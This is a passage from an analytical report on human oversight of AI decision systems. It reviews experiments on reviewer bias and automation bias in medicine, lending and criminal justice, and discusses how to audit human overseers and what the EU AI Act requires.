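Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of whom were students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a simulated AI. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, while the other half saw the AI's answer first. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but they made its accuracy fall from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the second ten, 50 percent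 on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

Judging first made no difference overall. In the last block, physicians who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer got 52 percent right in the end, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 14 points either way on this 13-point difference, so the trial is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

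The physicians lost confidence in their unaided answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers stayed about as accurate throughout. A physician who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI may conclude that their own hearing is at fault. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, although more said so when asked directly about changes.

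The trial didn't measure disparity between patients. In some experiments that did, people also judged before seeing the AI's answer. Groh's doctors typed their diagnoses before seeing the skin disease tool's suggestion, and the disparity still widened among primary care doctors. The physicians in the chest pain trial answered each question before consulting GPT-4, and nearly all of the disparity remained. Neither experiment included people who saw the AI's answer first, so it's unclear whether judging first affected the disparity.

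Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation could even entrench a prejudice, because it makes reviewers less willing to change their minds. Suppose a lender has already written "refuse" on a minority applicant's file when a fair AI recommends approval. Approving the loan would now mean admitting a mistake, so the lender may look for reasons not to. A lender who saw the recommendation first might have started by looking for reasons to approve. If the lender is fair and the AI is prejudiced, the same reluctance to change the decision is useful. An experiment could test this by varying whether reviewers judge first and whether the AI is fair. Judging first should leave a larger disparity than seeing the advice first when the AI is fair, and a smaller one when it is biased.

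### Explanations

In principle, an explanation lets a reviewer see that a recommendation rests on something irrelevant. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people without special expertise to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw an AI's recommendations, which were wrong in stereotyped ways, labeling some male teachers as professors and some female professors as teachers. Some participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted, which were gendered words for one group and words about the job for another. The two sets of highlights came from different text classifiers that gave the same recommendations.

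Without highlights, participants mistook 41 percent of the female professors and 22 percent of the male professors for teachers. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, but highlighting words about the job widened it.

The gap narrowed partly because participants made the same mistake about more men. Highlights didn't make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and accuracy was between 57 and 59 percent in all three groups. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when gendered words were highlighted instead of job-related ones, but those overrides were no more accurate. Participants seem to have reacted to the words by pushing back against the stereotype, whether or not the AI was wrong.

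Sharing errors more equally can still be an improvement if nobody knows how to prevent them. But the method works only when the AI is biased in the direction the highlighted words suggest. If a model used gendered words to compensate for an old bias, reviewers might undo the compensation. A company could also make biased advice look fair by choosing which words the explanation highlights. Participants rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when they saw words about the job and 2.5 when they saw gendered words, although the recommendations were identical.

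Explanations can also persuade people to accept a bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 Americans to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a simple, deliberately biased statistical model, which predicted that three out of five men but only two out of five women would. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model counted women's colleges as a disadvantage. Some participants in each version also saw a chart of how much each fact had influenced the prediction.

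In both versions, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who didn't. When the chart included gender, participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair, but they still followed its bias more. They didn't notice when the chart included universities. Some adopted the model's reasoning, including one who wrote that somebody from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

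Halfway through the experiment, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model favoured men, and told some of those who saw universities which ones were women's colleges. One participant wrote afterwards that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants without charts didn't significantly change how equally they treated men and women. Those with charts made more equal decisions in the university version, but this mostly undid the harm the charts had caused. Participants given both the chart and the disclosure made decisions no more equal than those given neither.

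In every version, participants corrected the model by approving men and women at more equal rates than it did, though nobody worked without the model for comparison. However, Goyal and colleagues compared approval rates for all men and all women, not for men and women who were equally likely to repay. They had assigned genders to real loan records in a way that made women less likely to have repaid, which helps explain why the charts made participants' decisions both more accurate and less equal.

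*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports that charts of an AI's bias made people much fairer, but its method can't support that conclusion. The researchers gave 48 Americans parole cases in which race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were simulated and right only half the time, and the charts showed random numbers. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, ignoring which group was judged more accurately.

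| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap, in points | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| With AI | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 11 | 14 |

The last column shows the average gap for people who are right 60 percent of the time whatever the candidate's race, which is about how accurate the participants were. Someone who judges only four candidates of each race will rarely do equally well on both, so chance alone produces an average gap, which shrinks as the number of decisions grows. This effect would account for about 13 of the 16 points by which the gap shrank, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions wouldn't matter.

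### Discussion among peers

The chest pain videos in the GPT-4 trial came from an earlier experiment without AI, reported in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021). In 2019, the researchers showed 840 American clinicians a video of either the white man or the Black woman. The clinicians estimated the patient's risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days and chose a treatment. At first, they chose the recommended treatment, referral to the emergency department, in 22 percent of responses for the white man and 14 percent for the Black woman.

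The clinicians then watched the video twice more and could revise their answers each time. Some worked alone, and the others belonged to anonymous networks of 40, in which each person saw the average risk estimate of four colleagues. In the networks, the referral rate for the Black woman rose from 14 to 27 percent, while the rate for the white man didn't change significantly. Among clinicians who worked alone, both rates hardly changed. Extra time to think was therefore not enough to close the gap between the patients, which is another reason to doubt that judging first would reduce prejudice.

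Centola and colleagues say that the networks showed no bias in their final recommendations. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = .22), but the test used only seven trials, too few to rule out a moderate gap. Race and sex also changed together, as in the GPT-4 trial.

The improvement came from sharing numbers, since the clinicians never saw their colleagues' arguments or treatment choices. Those whose risk estimates were furthest from the correct 16 percent revised them most, and those whose estimates improved tended to choose better treatments. The Black woman's care had more room to improve, because 30 percent of clinicians had at first chosen to send her home for a week, compared with 23 percent for the white man. A panel of recruiters has no correct number to converge on, and if they share a stereotype, seeing one another's scores may only make them more confident in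 it.

Discussion may also make people rely more on an AI. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who decided alone with 92 groups of two or three who discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. The participants were online workers who predicted whether real defendants would reoffend. They all saw predictions from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that some American courts have used.

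Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate. But groups and individuals didn't differ significantly on the other four fairness measures, including how often they wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. With five measures, one positive result (p = .028) could easily be luck. Groups also followed the AI's wrong predictions 68 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for individuals. Group members sometimes used the AI to settle disagreements, so part of the groups' apparent fairness may have come from following its advice more closely.

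Disparity and accuracy often moved separately in these experiments. The table leaves out Daish and colleagues, whose disparity figures can't be compared across conditions.

| Change to the task | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first (Schlicker and colleagues) | Not measured | No overall change |
| Highlighting gendered words (Schoeffer and colleagues) | Smaller | No clear change |
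| Highlighting words about the job (Schoeffer and colleagues) | Larger | No clear change |
| Charts alone (Goyal and colleagues) | Larger | Higher |
| Adding disclosure to charts, university version (Goyal and colleagues) | Smaller | Slightly lower |
| Sharing risk estimates, no AI (Centola and colleagues) | Smaller | Higher |
| Group discussion (Chiang and colleagues) | Smaller on one measure of five | No clear change |

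### Choosing reviewers by tested skill

An organisation can also choose who does the task instead of changing it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study of face matching, in which software suggests that two photographs show the same person and a human checks the suggestion. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of face recognition. The highest scorers' judgements of how similar faces were tended to be closest to those of the six facial-recognition systems in the study. David Dobolyi, who led the research, argues that organisations should measure how well a reviewer does the task, as they would for an AI model.

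Choosing skilled reviewers is sensible, but a reviewer who agrees with the software may still miss its mistakes, because someone who sees faces the way it does may be fooled by the same pairs. The study didn't test whether choosing skilled reviewers reduces disparity. Agreement between people and some of the systems also differed for Black and white faces, so a single overall score could hide a problem.

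Suppose one candidate for reviewer correctly judges 96 percent of white pairs and 84 percent of Black pairs, and another correctly judges 88 percent of both. An agency that hires on average accuracy will choose the first, who averages 90 percent but is 12 points less accurate on Black pairs. The second would make fewer mistakes about Black people but more about white people and more overall. An agency can weigh this tradeoff only if it tests reviewers on each group separately.

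The best evidence that skill affects disparity comes from Groh's experiment, where the tool widened the gap among primary care doctors but not significantly among dermatologists. The two groups differ in more than skill, but a hospital could reasonably send difficult cases to dermatologists while it trains everyone else.

### Hiding the applicant's group

Hiding an applicant's race from reviewers makes it hard for them to penalise the applicant for it, even if they remain prejudiced. However, reviewers can sometimes infer an applicant's group from other facts. Jobindex's recruiters, for instance, may still guess gender from a candidate's career. One of Goyal's participants, who saw applicants' universities but not their gender, thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and began to worry about discrimination.

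That participant also shows that when a company hides who is a woman, its reviewers will struggle to notice that the AI is rejecting women. In the university version, the charts didn't make participants significantly more likely to see the model as unfair. Their ratings of its fairness fell only after the researchers disclosed its bias. Hiding the group is therefore most useful when the reviewer is the main source of prejudice, but it can leave a biased AI uncorrected.

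A company can hide a person's group from the reviewer without hiding it from the AI, and vice versa. Gillis and colleagues warn that removing group information from a tool's predictions can leave a reviewer's false beliefs uncorrected, though their experiment supports this only weakly. In medicine, the information may be essential, because a doctor needs to know the colour of a patient's skin to tell what Lyme disease should look like on it.

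### Requiring reasons for overrides

A lender who has to explain each override may hesitate to refuse somebody for a bad reason, and a manager can check the explanation. Reviewers who expect scrutiny may behave differently, as Dutch civil servants perhaps did after the childcare benefits scandal.

Kentucky judges had to give a reason for rejecting the bail recommendation, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough, and the racial gap still grew. Most of that gap came from differences between judges, so even a stricter requirement might have done little to reduce it. Nobody randomly varied the requirement, so the gap might have been larger without it. Goyal's experiment also can't show whether requiring reasons helps, because participants in every condition had to justify some of their decisions.

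Asking reviewers for reasons only when they override the AI also makes agreeing with it easier. This discourages good overrides as well as prejudiced ones, and reviewers never have to defend accepting a biased recommendation. A company could ask for reasons in both cases, but the extra paperwork may wear reviewers out. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention. Asking for reasons on a random sample of decisions, including agreements, might reduce this fatigue. An experiment should compare that policy with asking only about overrides and with never asking, using both a fair AI and a biased one.

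### Limiting discretion

The surest way to keep a reviewer's prejudice out of a decision is to stop the reviewer from changing it. Khan suggests giving prejudiced lenders less discretion for this reason, but a ban on changes would also stop a lender from approving an applicant who was rejected for missing three payments while in hospital.

In Schlicker's heart-sound trial, the value of letting physicians override the AI depended on how accurate the AI was. While it was 90 percent accurate, physicians using it were right only 81 percent of the time, so they would have done better to always follow it. When it was wrong every time, they were still right 58 percent of the time. If a hospital had banned overrides because of the AI's early accuracy, its physicians would have had to follow the wrong answers when the AI failed.

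Banning reviewers from overriding the AI leaves only the AI's own disparity, which helps if the AI is fairer than the people using it and does harm if it isn't. In Allegheny County, a ban would have more than doubled the racial gap in investigations, although that gap doesn't account for differences in how much danger the children were in. In Virginia, a ban would have removed judges' leniency towards young defendants without clearly helping Black defendants.

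Companies can also limit reviewers' discretion in one direction. Suppose 1,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants could all repay a loan, and a fair but imperfect AI would approve 800 from each group. A prejudiced lender notices context the AI missed and approves 30 more majority applicants, but only 10 more minority ones. The lender also refuses 50 minority applicants whom the AI would approve.

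| Overrides allowed | Majority approvals | Minority approvals | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Approvals only | 830 | 810 | 2 |
| Approvals and refusals | 830 | 760 | 7 |

Allowing overrides only to approve loans lets the lender use some of the missing context and blocks the most damaging use of prejudice. A disparity of 2 points remains, but both groups get more loans than they would if the bank banned overrides. However, the lender can't stop a loan when the AI has missed a sign of fraud. The bank could send those cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the applicant's group. In child protection, overrides in either direction are unsafe, because an unnecessary investigation can harm a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

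An organisation can instead weaken the AI's influence, as the descriptive flags did in the crisis hotline experiment. This protects people from the AI's prejudice but not from the reviewer's.

About a tenth of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a court could, in theory, let only such judges override it. To identify these judges, the court would need enough overrides from each one, because a judge with few might have a good record by luck. It would also need a way to estimate how the people it kept in jail would have behaved if released, since it can't observe that.

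## How can overseers be audited as well as models?

A court that wants to let only its best judges override an algorithm first has to find out who they are. Similarly, a bank may need to know whether its lenders correct the AI's mistakes or add prejudice of their own. Testing the AI alone won't show this, and asking the lenders probably won't either, so the bank has to audit its lenders and the AI together.

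### An audit of one bank

The bank would start by logging, for every application, the AI's recommendation, the lender's final decision, the lender's identity and, where lenders judge first, their initial view. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions use personal data, recommends something similar. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes recording and analysing every override and examining a sample of the decision logs, for example 10 percent. The checklist has no item on comparing overrides between groups.

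The bank would make that comparison next, and it would have to separate overrides that help an applicant from overrides that hurt one. Suppose a fair AI recommends approving 800 of 1,000 majority applicants and 800 of 1,000 equally creditworthy minority applicants.

| AI's recommendation | Majority overrides | Minority overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (800 per group) | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Refuse (200 per group) | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
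| Total | 100 | 100 |

The lenders' overrides turned fair recommendations into a disparity of 8 percentage points, with 820 majority applicants and 740 minority applicants getting loans. A manager who saw only the override totals would miss this, because the lenders overrode the AI equally often for both groups. Gaudeul and colleagues, who studied how professionals used a fair AI, also recommend reviewing overrides.

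With real applicants, the bank can't assume that both groups are equally creditworthy, and the lenders might have seen something in the minority files that the AI missed. To rule this out, the bank could slip in invented applications that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's group. Security staff are already tested in a similar way. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one.

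The bank could send both versions of an application to the same lender several weeks apart, or to different lenders. It could also vary the AI's recommendation and leave it out of some files. Comparing the lenders' decisions across these versions would distinguish selective adherence from a prejudice that doesn't depend on the AI.

The EDPS checklist also suggests periodically testing people without the system to see what they decide on their own. Without that measurement, their agreement with the system is hard to interpret. The EDPS report cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. As with the Dane County judges, the officers might have made some of the same decisions without the system.

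Borderline applications make the best tests. Khan's lender treats the groups differently only when the AI's estimate of risk is between 0.4 and 0.5, so an obviously safe application wouldn't reveal the difference. Some agencies can't safely use fake cases. An invented report of child abuse could take an investigator away from a real child, so a child protection agency would do better to use old cases in training sessions.

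The bank should also assign real applications to lenders at random. Otherwise a lender whose branch has many applicants with irregular incomes will look harsh beside a colleague with easier files. Random assignment makes everyone's files similar on average, so a large difference in two lenders' decisions probably comes from the lenders themselves. Comparing lenders can't reveal a prejudice that all of them share, but the paired test files can.

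Finally, the bank can check who repaid. Suppose that among applicants whom lenders approved against the AI's advice, 12 percent of the majority group and 5 percent of the minority group later default. The lenders may have demanded more of minority applicants before making an exception for them. Or they may have applied the same standard to everyone, and the minority group may have included more very safe borrowers whom the AI had misjudged. To learn whether the people it normally refuses would repay, the bank would have to approve a few borderline applicants at random and accept the losses.

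### How many cases does it take?

Imagine that a lender overrides 70 percent of the AI's refusals when the applicant belongs to the majority and 60 percent when the applicant belongs to the minority. The number of cases the bank needs from each group to detect a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

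The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so one fair lender in 20 will fail the test by chance. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will detect a real gap of this size four times in five. For rates of 60 and 70 percent, the bank needs about 350 cases per group.

Smaller gaps take far more cases to detect. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's survey of the public, the dismissal rates were 8.6 percent for the Dutch name and 12.3 percent for the Moroccan name. Telling those rates apart takes about 1,070 cases per group. With the survey's 792 participants, an ordinary two-sided test had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a gap that size.

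A single lender may never review enough applications. If a lender sees six recommended refusals a day and a fifth of them concern minority applicants, collecting 350 minority cases takes about 290 working days. With four majority cases for every minority case, about 230 minority cases are enough to detect the 10-point gap, but collecting them still takes about 190 working days. Detecting the smaller gap requires about 730 minority cases, or 610 working days. By then the bank may have replaced the AI, and the lender may have left.

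A team of ten lenders would collect those cases in about one month for the larger gap and three months for the smaller one. But the team's figures are only averages. If nine lenders override 70 percent of refusals for both groups and the tenth has the 10-point gap, the team's rates will be 70 and 69 percent. Detecting that difference would take about 33,000 cases per group.

Testing everyone individually will also flag some fair reviewers. Suppose 20 of an organisation's 200 reviewers have the 10-point gap and the other 180 are fair. With 350 cases per group for each reviewer, the test will flag about 16 of the prejudiced reviewers and 9 of the fair ones. With only 35 cases per group, it will flag about 3 of the prejudiced reviewers and still flag 9 of the fair ones, so three-quarters of the reviewers it flags will be fair.

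Auditors can reduce this risk by combining each person's record with what they know about the team. Suppose reviewers' true gaps average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and one reviewer's log shows a gap of 20. If the log covers 35 cases per group, the best estimate of the reviewer's true gap is only about 5 points. If it covers 350, the estimate is about 14. When a bad record is short, auditors have good reason to give the reviewer more test files but little reason to discipline them.

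Paired test files require fewer decisions than ordinary cases because they remove the differences between applicants. If a lender judges both versions of each application and decides differently on a fifth of the pairs, about 155 pairs, or 310 decisions, are enough to detect a 10-point gap. Detecting the same gap from the log takes about 700 decisions.

### Testing raters

Developers could test raters in the same way, by showing them the same two chatbot answers twice, some weeks apart. Some comparisons would be repeated exactly, to measure how consistent the rater is, and others would change only the user's name.

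Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons with a white-sounding name and the same 100 with a Black-sounding name, and makes a different choice in 30 of them. The rater may just be inconsistent, especially if they also change 25 of 100 choices when the name stays the same. But inconsistency should change choices about equally in both directions. If the rater prefers the fighting answer only for the white-sounding name in 22 of the 30 cases and only for the Black-sounding name in 8, the gap is 14 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.6 percent of the time.

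Strong prejudice is much easier to find. The prejudiced rater in the mortgage example preferred the fighting answer 70 percent of the time for one group and 20 percent for the other. Fewer than 20 comparisons for each group would usually expose that gap. The test fails if raters recognise it, so developers would have to scatter the pairs among ordinary work and signal identity in several ways, such as through names and dialect.

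Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test their hypothesis that strain makes raters favour emotional answers. In the September 2026 version of their proposal, only the first of five predictions is about the raters themselves. They predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer unconditional validation.

The other four predictions concern the resulting chatbots. The emotional style should be strongest in answers about trauma or loneliness and weakest in answers to factual questions. Models trained by different workforces should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should spend much more of an answer validating the user's feelings than steering the user towards practical help. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, these models should tend to offer supportive conversation instead of a standard refusal.

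To look for this style, an auditor would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety questions, and collect at least five answers per prompt. Software would measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and how often the model refers people to professional help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. They have no results yet, and their hypothesis doesn't concern prejudice against groups.

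The pilot is also poorly suited to detecting human strain, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons used in the model's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't identify a cause. They present it as a test of their measurements and of whether an AI judge passes its own emotional style to another model. Testing the first prediction would require companies' private records of who rated what and when. A developer with those records could also check whether raters treat names more unequally late in a shift.

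One of their calculations applies to any audit of people who work together. If raters in clusters of 200 share an employer and a schedule, their judgments may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, which is an illustrative figure, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones:

$$\frac{1000}{1 + (200-1)\times 0.1} \approx 48$$

Lenders who share a manager may be correlated too, so the earlier sample sizes for a team are probably too low.

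### Evidence before reliance

An audit finds problems in a system that people already use. Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policies requiring human oversight help agencies adopt faulty algorithms on the promise that somebody will catch the errors. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

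*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) argues for keeping human oversight wherever tests show that it prevents harm, rather than abandoning it, as Walter takes Green to suggest. The simplest test compares actual outcomes under oversight with the outcomes if nobody had intervened. Walter wanted the AI Act, then still a proposal, to require such tests for every high-risk use. Where reviewers make decisions worse or add new biases, Walter wanted the law to limit or prohibit human oversight.

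That comparison would catch the lenders who turned a fair AI's recommendations into an 8-point disparity. It would miss the problem in the crisis hotline experiment, where clinicians probably reduced a biased model's disparity but had shown none without the model. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials as part of the Act's safety assessments. Those trials would catch both problems if they included people working without AI.

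Walter also recommends giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. In an experiment Walter ran with Biermann and Horton, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people spot the bias but didn't improve their decisions, while feedback improved both. Feedback works best where the task stays stable and somebody eventually learns the right answer, so it would be more useful to a radiologist than to a judge who keeps people in jail.

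A test before deployment can't guarantee that reviewers will still be careful two years later. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) proposes a more permanent arrangement that assumes overseers may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. As the EDPS report summarises, organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate overseers or limit their terms, involve several people in decisions and keep each body's powers narrow. People affected by decisions could challenge them in court, and organisations would publish how their oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

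Rotation stops one prejudiced lender from handling the same neighbourhood for years. A second lender who shares the first one's stereotype won't catch it, and their agreement will look like reliability, but published test results for each group could expose the stereotype. Laux accepts that no such design can remove all the risk, and the EDPS report warns that such designs may fail in an organisation whose own norms are biased.

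### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

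Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that human oversight should reduce risks to fundamental rights. That is broad enough to include discrimination by a reviewer, but the Article doesn't mention overseers' own prejudice, and the abilities it lists all concern understanding and controlling the machine. A prejudiced lender who refuses a minority applicant whom the AI would approve is using the power to override its output, which the Article requires the system to provide.

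Even the provision on automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems, neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and creates a duty that is hard to enforce. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, as Vicente and Matute found when they warned people about AI bias.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

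The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. European standards bodies are also writing a technical standard on oversight. The table of contents in the draft's German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has an entry for testing for automation bias but none for testing reviewers for prejudice. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of late 2026 for the AI Act standards, and DIN was still collecting public comments on this draft until October 7.

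### Objections to auditing people

A full log also records everything an employee decides, and the EDPS checklist would add average reaction times. Reviewers who expect managers to use the log against them may accept whatever the AI recommends, since agreeing rarely gets anyone into trouble. The bank could reduce this pressure by reporting results by team, telling staff that test files exist, and keeping individual results out of decisions about pay. The checklist also includes maximum workloads and breaks after distressing decisions, which would protect reviewers as well as applicants.

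Comparing overrides by ethnicity requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 amendment lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The amendment doesn't specify whether this includes a reviewer's bias. Companies must also delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties see it, which makes an outside audit difficult. Test files about invented applicants avoid most of these problems but can't measure the disparity among real ones. The bank can also hide ethnicity from its lenders and keep it in a separate file for the audit.

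Audits also risk blaming the most junior person involved. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The EDPS report describes how this could have happened with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on welfare between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management wanted volume. An audit that tested only the staff would have found their carelessness but not the targets that caused it. Auditors should therefore examine the instructions, deadlines and software as well as the staff. The EDPS checklist includes looking for root causes instead of scapegoats.

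Reviewers can also learn to satisfy the measure without becoming fairer. The lenders in the first table reversed 5 percent of the AI's approvals for majority applicants and 10 percent for minority applicants. They could equalise those rates by wrongly refusing 40 more majority applicants. Or they could stop overriding the AI altogether and let it refuse the applicant who missed payments while in hospital. Test files with a known right answer would expose both tactics. But to catch a loan officer who discourages minority customers from applying, the bank would have to send testers posing as customers.

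Auditors may be prejudiced too, or may want the bank to hire them again. Laux's measures apply to them as much as to reviewers, so the bank could rotate its auditors and publish their methods. The paired files depend less on an auditor's judgment than the rest of the audit, because nobody has to decide which applicant deserved the loan, and a second auditor can recount the results. But somebody still chooses which groups to test. If the bank tests only men's and women's names, its lenders can pass every year while refusing applicants because of their Moroccan names.
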